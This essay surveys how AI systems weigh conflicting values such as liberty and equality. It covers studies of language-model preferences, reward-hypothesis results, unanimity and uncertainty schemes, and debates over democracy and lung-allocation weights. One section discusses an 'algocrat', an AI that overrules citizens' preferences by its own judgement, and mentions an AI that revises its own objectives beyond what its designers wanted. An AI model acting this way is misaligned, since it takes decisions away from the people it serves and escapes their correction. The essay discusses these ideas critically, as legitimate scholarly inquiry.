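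These results don't show that the models could rank every pair. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked "A" in both orders. It consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o picks "A" to express indifference, and treating such answers as a 50–50 split made their utilities fit better. But GPT-4o might do the same if it couldn't rank the options. A small improvement like Chang's, such as an offer of $3,010, could help distinguish indifference from an inability to rank, but the changes to $1,000 and $10,000 are too large.

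Later studies have kept much of this design. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) counts an answer that picks neither option as half a vote for each. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that most models had almost complete preferences between portfolios. Yet adding a third portfolio that was strictly worse than one of the original two shifted the models' choices between those two, which should not happen with a complete ranking.

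### When models can decline to choose

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) first asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, drawing the pairs from 16 values such as privacy, justice and truthfulness. The models could also answer "equal" or "depends", and these neutral answers made up 48.2% to 100% of the total, depending on the model. A neutral answer is often the sensible one here, because ranking abstract values doesn't settle particular choices, as Chang's example of the emergency-room doctor shows.

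They also gave the models 3,000 dilemmas with concrete details. Llama models still mostly picked a side, but some small Mistral models were neutral in nearly every case. Much of the apparent decisiveness in forced-choice tests may therefore come from the test itself. But a model could answer "depends" because the dilemma leaves out an important fact or because it has learned to avoid controversy, and neither reason would show that the options can't be ranked.

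Excluding neutral answers about abstract values made the remaining answers better predictors of the models' choices in the dilemmas. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation between its stated ranking of values and its forced choices rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

A model's answer is easier to judge when we know that no ranking follows from the facts. Suppose Ann ranks four things A, B, C and D, from best to worst. Her ranking doesn't tell us whether she would rather have A and D or B and C, because A is better than either B or C but D is worse than both. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, put questions like this to GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model OSS-120B. All four nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle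 contained twenty. They rarely mentioned that they were making an assumption.

This assumption is called lexical priority, and Rawls adopted it for basic liberties only after a long argument. An AI agent that assumed it on a voter's behalf could give up everything else she wanted for the item at the top of her list. Letting models answer "not enough information" helped on some tasks, but on one task it also led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose that answer when Ann's preferences did settle the question.

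### The same model with a different task

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's rankings barely changed when they rephrased the question, added typing errors or put the question after pages of computer code. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether the task mattered, by having five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, make the same kind of choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task.

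The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed nearly the same across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. For example, saving a life usually ranked above receiving money. The exchange rates between outcomes were much less stable. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. When writing a school essay, Claude ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings.

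In a separate test, the models compared countries on questions such as which is more democratic or has better "vibes". For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the writing task made a statistically significant difference more often (22 of 60 comparisons) than paraphrasing did (3 of 30).

Like people, models judge differently in different settings, so a model's weight for liberty measured in one setting may not hold in another. A government that asked a model for a policy memo and then for a press release might get advice based on two different weightings, even though the government's own views had not changed.

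A single ranking may also be too few to describe a model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) had open-weight models choose between every pair of items in each of four sets, one of which came from the Moral Machine, a collection of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Several orderings predicted the choices better than a single one. This is consistent with the idea that models draw on several values, but two of the sets concerned facts, such as the populations of American cities, so multiple orderings do not necessarily reflect multiple values.

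### How models from different labs resolve conflicts

AI companies publish principles for their models to follow, and these principles can conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that each put two values in conflict. They gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models did on more than 70,000.

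One request concerned charging different prices in regions with different incomes. One OpenAI model emphasised social equity and another emphasised the market. The AI judges found that both answers, though reasonable, broke OpenAI's rules against taking sides. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a question may have no neutral answer.

Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok efficiency. The pattern by company was more mixed for social equity and justice, the value closest to equality. Two models from one company could differ even though the company had trained both to follow the same document.

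The document itself was sometimes the problem. Where OpenAI's five models disagreed most, the judges found problems with all five answers in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% where the models disagreed least. The judges were also language models, and any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time. These figures don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to be difficult and rewrote many so that the user pushed for one side.

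In 2025, Maarten Buyl and colleagues studied how conflicts between principles are handled in training data. When principles conflict or don't settle a case, whoever compares two answers has to use judgement, which the researchers call "alignment discretion". They found that models trained on these comparisons develop their own ways of applying the principles, which can differ from those of the human raters. A company can therefore publish a list of values without choosing, or even knowing, how much weight its models will give each one.

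### Cars, taxes and votes

Researchers can also infer weights from what an AI system does. Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, considers a self-driving car that brakes when it is sufficiently confident that an object is a pedestrian. Suppose 1% of the objects it meets are pedestrians, and a slightly more cautious setting would make it brake for an extra 0.1% of pedestrians for each extra 1% of harmless objects. If its present setting is optimal, its designers treated a needless stop as about a thousandth as bad as failing to brake for a pedestrian.

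Bontempi recovered such ratios accurately for simulated agents that actually minimized a weighted sum. He also suggests that a driver in Naples who accepts a car trained in the Arizona desert implicitly puts less weight on human life than the car's designers did. This inference is weaker, since the driver may not know how the car was trained.

Systems built to set economic policy make their weights explicit. In the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues published in 2022, simulated workers gathered and traded materials and built houses. One program learned to set tax rates while the workers learned to earn the most under them. The program maximized total income multiplied by equality, which ran from 0, when one worker had everything, to 1, when all had the same. In a 2020 version, the program scored 16% higher than a leading formula from tax theory.

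Multiplying the two may look like a neutral compromise, but with four workers it gives exactly the same score as this weighted sum:

(2 × lowest income) + (4/3 × second lowest) + (2/3 × third lowest) + (0 × highest)

With incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 40, both methods give 66.7. An extra dollar for the richest worker adds nothing, because the fall in equality cancels the rise in productivity. Few people would call that a balance between the two. The product of equality and productivity also leaves out how hard people work and how free they are. Zheng and colleagues tried another objective that counted effort as a cost and gave more weight to workers with lower incomes, but this different weighting is also contested.

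In Democratic AI, published in 2022, Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind trained a program to divide money in a way that people would vote for. Players with unequal amounts of money decided how much to put into a shared fund, which grew, and the program divided the proceeds. It was trained on the votes of simulated players and then tested on real ones. The program learned to reward people for the share of their money they put in, which helped those who had started with little. It won more votes than rivals that divided the fund equally or in proportion to the amount each person put in.

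This objective doesn't require anyone to choose a weight for equality, but it counts every vote the same, however much each voter stands to gain or lose. Three players who each gain a little can outvote one who loses a lot. Koster and colleagues recognized that a program that maximizes votes could therefore neglect a minority.

In a 2025 study, Koster and other colleagues trained a program to manage a shared resource that would run out unless players gave something back. The objective this time was to maximize the players' total return instead of votes. The program learned to share generously when resources were plentiful and to temporarily give less to players who kept too much. Players ended up with more in total and more equal shares, although equality was not part of the objective. The researchers then wrote a simpler version of the policy that they could explain, and players preferred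 it.

The *LLM Economist*, also from 2025, replaces the AI Economist's workers with language models playing people drawn from American census statistics. Another language model proposes tax rates to raise the total welfare of up to a hundred workers. The workers can also vote, which raised welfare further. But both the welfare and the votes come from language models, so how much we can learn about a real electorate from the simulation depends on how closely those models behave like people.

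## Must an optimizing AI adopt one contested weighting?

The AI Economist maximized income multiplied by equality because its designers chose that formula, and many people would have chosen another. If the following argument is sound, every AI that maximizes a single number is in the same position:

1. An AI that maximizes a single number ranks any two options as better, worse or equal.
2. If one option is better for liberty and the other for equality, ranking them means taking a side on how much of one value offsets a loss of the other.
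3. No single tradeoff between these values is uniquely correct.
4. So the AI applies one tradeoff where others would be just as reasonable.

### What a reward can express

The first step is true of any scalar objective. Computer scientists have also worked out exactly which goals a single number can represent. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, which means that they try out actions and get a numerical reward after each one. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, proposed that all goals amount to maximizing the expected total of such rewards. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, proved that this holds if and only if the preferences behind a goal are complete and transitive and also meet three other conditions:

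- **Independence:** Mixing A and B with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which of them ranks higher.
- **Continuity:** If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal indifference:** Putting the same event before two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed number from 0 to 1, which depends only on the event.

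An AI that cannot rank a school ban against the present law has incomplete preferences, so no reward can represent them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the more general point that describing any goal with a reward rules out incommensurability.

Continuity makes the AI's tradeoffs very precise. If it ranks school vouchers above the present law, and the present law above a ban, there must be exact odds, which few legislators could name, at which it is indifferent between the present law and a gamble between vouchers and a ban. The odds might be 37% for vouchers and 63% for a ban.

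Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that one reward can replace several only if it ranks every way of behaving as some weighted sum of the separate rewards would. To see why, suppose an AI can add 2 to liberty, add 2 to equality, or toss a coin to choose between them. The coin toss adds 1 to each on average, so it is best if the aim is to make the lower of the two averages as high as possible. But under any single reward, the coin toss's expected reward is halfway between the rewards for the other two actions, so it can't be higher than both. For similar reasons, a single reward can't reproduce a lexical order like Rawls's, except in trivial cases.

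These results concern rewards that depend only on the AI's current situation and action. Designers can use other formulas if they score the final outcome as a whole, as the AI Economist's designers did, but any such score still ranks every pair of outcomes. David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues defended single rewards in 2021, partly because such rewards "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". That is true, but it won't reassure anyone who thinks no single combination is correct. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) is a reply to their defense.

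A better reply is that an AI can maximize a score for its answers, and so rank them completely, without ranking the policies they are about. Suppose its developers reward it whenever its answer matches the view of a panel of experts. If the experts think that neither the ban nor the present law is better, and that the two are not equally good, the AI scores highest by saying so. This works for an AI that only gives advice, but one that has to act can't carry out the answer "neither".

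### Reasons to think no tradeoff is uniquely correct

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, relies on Chang's idea of parity. If two options are on a par, any scores will misrepresent them. Goodman's main example is an algorithm that scores job applicants and should treat men and women fairly. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues showed that such an algorithm usually can't meet all of these conditions:

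- Of the men who score 70%, 70% would do the job well, and the same is true of the women and of every other score.
- Men who would do the job well get the same average score as women who would do it well.
- Men who would do the job badly get the same average score as women who would do it badly.

Suppose half the women and a fifth of the men would do the job well. By the first condition, the average score must be 50% for women and 20% for men. Write *x* for the average score of the good applicants and *y* for that of the bad ones. The other two conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same for both sexes, so:

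0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5

0.2*x* + 0.8*y* = 0.2

The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means the algorithm would have to predict everyone's performance perfectly.

The proof shows only that these ideas of fairness conflict. Goodman concludes that they are on a par and that only people can commit to one of them, but one could still matter more than the others, as with liberty and equality. An employer might think the first condition is the most important, for instance, because without it the scores would mislead whoever reads them.

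Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls any choice between incommensurable options hard, so the argument doesn't depend on parity. Wang distinguishes identifying a hard choice from resolving it. Resolving one means coming to prefer an option through deliberation, not just picking one.

An AI that maximizes a weighted sum can't identify hard choices, because it always finds a best option or a tie. An AI that lists the Pareto-efficient options can't identify them either. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option is better in some respect, so both are Pareto-efficient, but nobody should find the choice hard.

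Wang imagines ethics experts who agree, with complete certainty, that no exact weights are correct. An AI with exact weights would disagree with them about close cases, and more data about people's values wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Wang makes an exception for pure utilitarians and Rawlsians, whose theories supposedly leave no hard choices. The exception seems too generous to Rawls, since his ordering of principles still requires legislators to weigh basic liberties against each other.

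The legal scholar Allan McCay thinks an AI might excel at other tasks but fail to resolve these conflicts rationally, which would make it only "super-ish" rather than superintelligent. But if no correct tradeoff exists, failing to find one doesn't show a lack of intelligence.

### Could a more capable AI find the correct weighting?

Value monists, and some people who think values are comparable, will hold that there can be a uniquely correct tradeoff. They can argue that people's failure to find it is weak evidence that a much more capable AI would also fail.

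Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has offered a general reason for optimism about what AI can learn. He thinks true statements form a "relatively simple web", while lies are disconnected from it. Queloz's *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* illustrates the idea with a noughts-and-crosses grid whose only cross is on the left of the middle row. If someone deletes the fact that the cross is not in the right-hand column, we can still infer it from other facts about the grid. An AI could use such connections to fill gaps and correct errors in what it has learned about geography, for instance.

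Queloz doubts that this will work as well for ethics. If pluralists are right, we cannot infer how strongly equality counts in favour of a ban from how strongly liberty counts against it. And if two values favour different policies, that is not a sign that we are wrong about either, whereas if two reports about where Prague is conflict, at least one is false.

This seems right about weights, but ethics has some structure that an AI could use. Given that the present law is better than the ban with pianos, it can infer that the present law is also better than the ban without them. Such inferences extend the comparisons it already has, but they don't supply the weight that would settle a new conflict.

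Even if a correct weight exists, someone would have to recognize it. In mathematics, a proof checker can do this. Bowling and colleagues, for example, published a version of their proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so readers don't have to trust whoever wrote it. Suppose one AI claims that the correct weight on liberty is 1.4. A proof checker could confirm that this follows from certain moral axioms, but it could also confirm a proof from another AI that might derive 1.6 from different axioms.

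Cases where nearly everyone knows the answer, such as whether slavery was wrong, are easy because every reasonable weighting gives the same verdict. If the reasonable weightings include every weight on liberty from 1 to 2, both AIs will answer every case correctly in a test made up of such cases. They will still disagree about the hypothetical ban, which ranks above the present law only if the weight on liberty is below 1.5.

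Other tests don't seem any better. The two AIs could make identical predictions about what a ban would do to schools, so no result would prove either wrong. If ten AIs agreed on 1.4, they might just have learned it from the same books. In *an incommensurability benchmark*, a 2026 forum post, McCay suggests "a sort of Turing Test of incommensurability". Such a test might show whether an AI handles value conflicts as sensibly as people do, but not which weight is correct.

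The monist can answer that good arguments have changed people's minds about values before, and that perhaps an AI will find an argument for 1.4 that nearly everyone accepts after careful thought. Such agreement would be evidence for 1.4, though a very persuasive AI might also convince people of something false. Until then, a weaker version of the original conclusion holds. Even if one weighting is correct, an AI that maximizes a single number will apply a weighting that nobody can show to be correct.

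### Several weightings and a unanimity rule

Wang suggests giving an AI several reward models with slightly different weights and letting it prefer an option only if every model scores that option higher. If the models' rankings conflict, the AI treats the choice as hard. For example, models with liberty weights of 1.2 and 1.8 rank the hypothetical ban and the present law differently, so the AI has no preference between them. Adding pianos improves the ban slightly, but the rankings still conflict, so the AI still has no preference. No single weighting can produce this result, because even a tiny improvement would break a tie.

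This AI doesn't maximize a single number, so it escapes the first step of the argument. But someone has to choose the range of weights, and the range determines the verdict:

| Weights on liberty | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.4 | The ban is better |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | No verdict |
| 1.6 to 2.0 | The present law is better |

A range is still easier to agree on than a single weight. Someone who favours 1.2 and someone who favours 1.8 can both accept a range from 1 to 2. But if the designers include every possible weight to satisfy everyone, the AI will have a preference only when one option is at least as good on every value.

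The rule also rarely allows two different options to count as equally good. If two policies offer different amounts of liberty, models that weight liberty differently can't all score them as a tie. The AI will therefore call the choice hard even if people are indifferent between the two policies.

An AI that has to act also needs a default for when its models conflict. If the default is to keep things as they are, the present law stays in place, just as it would with a weight above 1.5. In a country that had already banned private schools, the same default would keep the ban.

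### Uncertainty about the weights

An AI could instead give each possible weighting a probability and choose the policy with the highest expected score. The computer scientist Stuart Russell favours a version of this approach, in which a machine starts out uncertain about what people value and learns from their choices.

While it is learning, such an AI still acts on a single weight. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability to a liberty weight of 1.2 and a 40% probability to 1.8. The ban scores +1.2 with the first weight and −1.2 with the second, so its expected score is (0.6 × 1.2) − (0.4 × 1.2) = 0.24. The expected weight is 1.44, which gives the ban the same score, 6 − (4 × 1.44) = 0.24. The AI therefore ranks policies exactly as it would if it were certain that the weight was 1.44.

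As with the percentages of permissible rankings, the result can depend on which value has a fixed weight. If every weight on liberty from 1 to 2 is equally likely, the ban ties with the present law. If liberty's weight is instead fixed at 1, and every shared weight on equality and welfare from 0.5 to 1 is equally likely, the ban's expected score is (6 × 0.75) − 4 = 0.5, so it wins. The designers therefore have to choose the scale as well as the probabilities.

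If there is a correct weight and we don't know it, this is still a sensible way to act. But Wang objects that it makes no sense to be uncertain about the correct weight if there isn't one. Goodman similarly objects to Russell's proposal. If two options are on a par, a person may have no preference until she chooses, so the AI can't learn that preference from her past behavior.

### Separate scores for each value

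Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, recommend research on AI systems that keep a separate score for each value. They describe someone choosing between staying in a democracy, at the risk of severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Separate scores would make clear why the choice is hard, which a single score would hide.

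Separate scores don't select an action, though. Skalse and Abate's definition of a task with several rewards includes a rule that ranks every way of behaving. Designers still have to choose that rule, but they aren't limited to weighted sums.

One common rule is to maximize one value while keeping another above a minimum. Suppose an AI must maximize welfare while keeping expected liberty at 5 or more, and has three policies:

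| Policy | Liberty | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 5 |

The AI ranks A above B because B offers too little liberty. But a coin toss between B and C averages 5 for liberty and 7 for welfare, while a coin toss between A and C averages 5.5 and 4.5, so the AI ranks the toss between B and C higher. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such rules violate independence. People who consider the minimum a right will also object that this gamble gives the country a 50% chance of ending up below it. So the designers have to decide both how high to set the minimum and whether it applies to averages or to actual results.

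In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that methods like these only postpone the problem. When the AI acts, it has to rely on a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. Spizzirri thinks that an AI that chooses arbitrarily can no longer claim to follow human values. That seems too strong, because if two policies really are incommensurable, our values don't favour either, and a coin toss doesn't imply that a point of liberty is worth any particular amount of equality. But someone still has to set the odds. If the AI chooses at random from a list of three versions of the ban and one of the present law, it has a 75% chance of picking a ban.

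### Standards for particular roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that AI systems shouldn't try to maximize the satisfaction of people's preferences. In their view, each system should follow standards that suit its social role, and everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. An assistant for civil servants, for example, might set out the likely effects of a school ban and the arguments on each side, but never recommend a policy. It wouldn't need an exchange rate between liberty and equality to do this.

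This may be the best approach for an AI that gives advice, but Wang objects that the standards for a role can conflict too. If the assistant has to be both candid and impartial, for example, someone must decide whether it may tell a minister that the harm to Charedi families is a strong reason against a ban. Spizzirri similarly says that telling an AI to be helpful and harmless describes a conflict without resolving it.

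*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems use "thick models of value", which represent people's reasons as well as their choices. With such a model, an assistant might work out that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, not just the longest possible life. These models are still mostly theoretical, according to the paper. Understanding why parents value a Charedi school might help an AI suggest a better policy, but it wouldn't determine how much their reasons should count against other children's prospects. The people who negotiate the standards would have to settle that, and someone would have to decide who takes part in the negotiations.

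### Handing hard choices to people

Chang proposes in *Human in the Loop!* that machines should recognize when options are on a par and get a person to choose. She would let a machine toss a coin if it is merely uncertain, but when options are on a par, she would not let it rely on a prediction of what the person would choose. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang argued in a 2025 talk that if a machine acts on such a prediction and the person never commits, the machine's values and the person's will diverge.

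Handing hard choices to a person is often impractical. A self-driving car can't stop to ask its passenger how to divide a small risk between a cyclist and an oncoming driver, and Wang notes that handing over every hard choice would defeat the car's purpose and make it dangerous. The car could choose at random. In principle, an AI could also resolve a hard choice by revising its own objectives, as Sartre's student might by deciding what sort of person to be. Wang thinks no current AI can do this in the way people do, and that an AI with this ability might adopt objectives its designers never wanted.

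Even when there is time to ask, the AI has to work out which choices are hard, and that depends on the range of weights its designers gave it. With a range from 1.0 to 1.4, it would favour the ban without asking anyone. It also needs a default in case nobody answers.

People can instead choose the rule in advance. Wang describes a study by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of ways to allocate donated livers in the United States. One ranks patients by medical urgency, minus a penalty for distance from the donor's hospital. A smaller penalty helps very sick patients who live far away, but livers then spend longer in transit, which can damage them. The researchers identified the Pareto-efficient rules and left policymakers to choose among them. Once policymakers have set the penalty, a program can apply it to every liver. The program still uses one contested weighting,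 but people chose it and can change it.

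## Who may decide what calculation leaves open?

Policymakers who set the distance penalty for donated livers choose a weighting for patients who might have preferred another. If several weightings are permissible, the policymakers can't defend theirs by saying that the others are mistaken. One could conclude that the people who must live with the choice should make it.

### From permissible weightings to a vote

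The argument for that conclusion goes roughly like this:

1. Several weightings of liberty, equality and welfare are permissible, and they favour different laws.
2. A country can have only one law on private schools, so some people will live under a weighting they reject.
3. Nobody can justify this to them by showing that their own weighting is wrong.
4. The law can still respect them if they had an equal say in making it.
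5. So the people whom the law binds should choose it by voting.

The last step doesn't follow, because voting isn't the only procedure that treats people equally. Suppose 60 of 100 citizens give liberty a weight of 1.4 and the other 40 give it 2.0. The hypothetical ban on private schools is better than the present law if the weight is below 1.5.

| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | The ban |
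| Use the weight of one citizen, picked at random | A 60% chance of the ban |
| A machine averages everyone's weights | The present law, because the average is 1.64 |
| Bargaining | Perhaps a ban that exempts cheap religious schools |

If both policies are permissible, we still need another reason to choose one procedure over the other. The lottery has an advantage over voting. If the same 40 of the 100 citizens disagreed with the majority about a long series of laws, they would lose every vote but win about 40% of the lotteries. But a lottery could also impose a weighting that 99 of the citizens reject.

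Bargaining can protect people who have an unusual amount at stake, such as Charedi families. But each side's power depends on what happens if the talks fail. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) models regions that pool their donated organs. Pooling wastes fewer organs, so every region can gain. But a rule that treats all patients equally may take so many organs from regions with many donors that those regions would do better alone. Okada proposes limiting the transfers to keep these regions in the pool. Their patients would then keep some advantage just because they live near more donors.

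The averaging machine gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the 60 citizens reported a weight of 1.0 instead of 1.4, the average would fall to 1.4 and the ban would win. In a majority vote between two options, nobody can gain by voting against their real preference. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman discusses a more elaborate machine proposed by the physicist César Hidalgo, in which each citizen trains a bot to negotiate laws with other citizens' bots. Lechterman objects that people work out what they want partly by arguing with one another, and the bots would leave that out.

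### Would a better ruler make voting obsolete?

Lechterman also imagines an "algocrat", an AI that has read everything people have digitized and governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. It takes citizens' preferences into account but can overrule them. In a 2021 survey that Lechterman cites, 51% of Europeans wanted to replace at least some politicians with AI, though only 31% of British respondents did.

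Lechterman argues that the leading defences of democracy may not work against an algocrat. Instrumentalists value democracy for its results, such as peace and respect for rights. They would have a moral obligation to hand over power if the algocrat reliably got better results and nobody could corrupt it. Other philosophers value democracy because giving people unequal political power treats some as inferior to others. But the algocrat isn't a member of society, so obeying it need not make anyone another citizen's inferior.

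This second point assumes that no group of people controls the algocrat. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay in favour of using AI to strengthen democracy, points out that companies can alter today's AI agents at any time. Any citizens who controlled an algocrat would have far more power than other citizens.

Lechterman's challenge also depends on there being a better result to find. If the ban and the present law are unranked, an AI can't improve on the voters' choice by picking the other policy, however intelligent it is. It might still carry out policies more competently. As before, policy P scores 8 for liberty, 3 for equality and 6 for welfare, and policy Q scores 4, 7 and 6. Suppose voters choose P but their government runs it badly and achieves only 7, 2 and 5. An algocrat that ran Q perfectly would do worse for liberty and better for the other two values. An AI that ran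 P perfectly would do better on all three. So an instrumentalist has a good reason to let the AI run the policy, but not to let it choose between P and Q.

That doesn't give instrumentalists a reason to leave the choice to voters either. One possible reason, which Lechterman considers, is that people may feel alienated from laws they don't make themselves. He thinks many people might accept this alienation in exchange for much less injustice. But they would get nothing in exchange if the AI were only choosing between unranked policies. If voters and the AI were equally likely to choose P, a vote would offer the same chances of each policy and also give people a say. That makes the vote better, for the same reason that Ann should prefer the envelope with the extra dollar.

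*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, August 2026) defends democracy by its results, even in a far future with advanced AI. It concedes that one traditional argument, that a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, will become weaker. If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time, independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If AI helped each voter to be right 99% of the time, voting could add at most one percentage point. This argument also assumes that there is a right answer, so it never applied to unranked policies.

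Goldstein and Salib expect other arguments to become stronger. Voters can notice that things are going badly and remove the government without knowing which policy is best. This ability will matter more if the future is harder to predict and long-lived rulers can entrench their mistakes. Compromise will matter more if humans share the world with many kinds of AI that have different goals.

These are better reasons for voting than permissibility alone, because elections let people revise a weighting when they change their minds. An AI that let voters reset its weights or dismiss it would be part of a democracy rather than replace it. But Goldstein and Salib defend liberal institutions as the best way to promote social welfare, which they measure mainly by whether people get what they prefer. Someone who cares more about equality could accept their predictions and still favour different institutions.

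### Courts or legislatures?

Even in a democracy, judges settle some conflicts between values. If there were a correct weighting and judges were better at finding it, that would be a reason to let them decide. Waldron (2009), in *Judges as moral reasoners*, considers the possibility that they are not better, because of the institution they work in rather than any moral ineptitude. For instance, a judge has to follow statutes and precedents even where these distract from the moral question. If several weightings are permissible, superior moral skill would matter even less, because there would be no single correct weighting.

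Philip Sales, then a High Court judge, argued in *Judges and Legislature* (2012) that the legislature gives effect to democracy and compromise in a pluralist society, while judges complete its laws by applying them. Parliament can exempt some schools from a ban or fund new schools, whereas a court usually has to rule for one side.

But statutes leave gaps, so judges can't avoid these choices entirely. In an Oxford thesis, Grant (2014) argues that incommensurability leaves judges with a range of reasonable but arbitrary rulings, and that even a large improvement to one option may not make it the only correct choice. The authority of law can sometimes give them a conclusive reason to choose. If privacy and free speech are unranked in a case, a judge can follow a precedent that favoured privacy, even though the first court could reasonably have ruled for free speech.

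The best rule for judges may also differ from the best account of value. *Fake Incommensurability* (Waldron 1994), a reply to Schauer, accepts that the right procedure for a legal institution may not be the one a perfect reasoner would use. For example, a constitution might forbid judges to weigh free speech against money because they would probably do it badly.

The best argument for giving courts a role is that they can protect minorities. A legislature might adopt an impermissible weighting, like that of Bernard Williams's bigoted majority. Courts could strike down laws based on such weightings and leave the legislature to choose among the permissible ones. Judges would still have to decide which weightings are permissible, and people will disagree about that too.

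### Setting the weights for donated lungs

The United States has tried dividing this work between analysts and public bodies when allocating donated lungs. In 2024, 3,710 people joined the waiting list and surgeons transplanted 3,340 lungs, according to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which oversees transplants, used to sort patients into groups, partly by their distance from the donor, and offer lungs to one group at a time. Since March 2023 it has scored each patient using a weighted sum of factors such as medical urgency and expected survival after a transplant.

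UNOS, the organization that ran the network, first inferred the weights implicit in the old rules from thousands of past rankings of patients. It then asked people to compare the factors two at a time. OPTN (2020) reported that nearly 200 people took part in the public version of this exercise. The network's lung committee also did the exercise. The results for two of the factors were very different from the old rules:

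| | Ease of getting the lungs to the patient | Priority for children |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules (inferred) | 81% | 4% |
| Lung committee | 9% | 26% |
| Public exercise | 10% | 22% |
| 2023 policy | 10% | 20% |

The committee also gave urgency three times as much weight as survival after a transplant, while several groups in the public exercise weighted them about equally. The 2023 policy gave each a weight of 25%. One person at the committee's meeting suspected that some respondents had been thinking of long-term survival. The plan at the time was to count only the first year after a transplant, but the final score counts five years.

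About 44% of the participants in the public exercise were transplant hospital professionals and 31% were patients. Many of the patients lived near Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part. UNOS staff said that informed participation mattered more than a very large sample. The exercise was a sensible way to consult people with experience, but it fell well short of letting everyone bound by the weights choose them.

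In *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues calculated what different weights would achieve. Simulating each policy took so long that an earlier redesign of the kidney rules had lasted a decade, so the team trained a program to predict the simulator's results and used it to search for Pareto-efficient policies. The committee proposed values for children's priority and ease of delivery that the team had identified as "critical" points. The team's simulations suggested that the new policy would prevent 62 deaths a year on the waiting list.

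However, the official simulation didn't screen out incompatible blood types, and after the new policy began, transplants to patients with type O blood fell from 308 to 276, according to *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants* from HRSA, the federal agency responsible for the network. OPTN changed the policy in September 2023 to improve these patients' access. Analysts could identify the simulation's mistake without anyone reconsidering how much urgency or survival should count.

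### A dispute over five percentage points

A later change was more controversial. HRSA found that hospitals were increasingly receiving lungs out of the official order, and in November 2025 OPTN's board voted to raise the weight on ease of delivery from 10% to 15%. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* explains that the other weights fell in proportion, so urgency went from 25% to 23.6%. The weight on delivery relative to urgency therefore rose by 59%, from 0.40 to 0.64. The board also changed how it scores delivery, so the effect on patients' rankings may be larger or smaller than the change in weights suggests.

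The change took effect in May 2026 under an emergency procedure, before the public could comment. The Lung Transplant Foundation complains in *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* (2026) that the board overrode the unanimous opposition of the lung committee. It says committee members feared that more of the most urgent patients would die waiting. Seventeen patient groups also objected, and one relative of a patient told HRSA that people waiting in California and Washington would have fewer donors.

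The board had a serious reason to act, because if lungs often go to patients out of order, the published weights no longer determine who gets them. But HRSA expects the change to reduce the problem, not end it. Modelling could help estimate the size of that reduction and how many more patients might die. How many deaths a more orderly system would be worth, if any, is a value judgement. The opponents can reasonably complain that the board made this judgement before it had good estimates.

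### Hidden weights

The opponents could at least see what had changed, because the weights were public. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that people can't properly review or contest government action they can't understand. People could then mistake a contested value judgement for a technical result. If a language model ranked the patients, for instance, a software update could change how much distance mattered without anyone announcing the change. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system's purpose, tests and versions, and that they hold a new public process for any update that in effect amends the rule the system applies.

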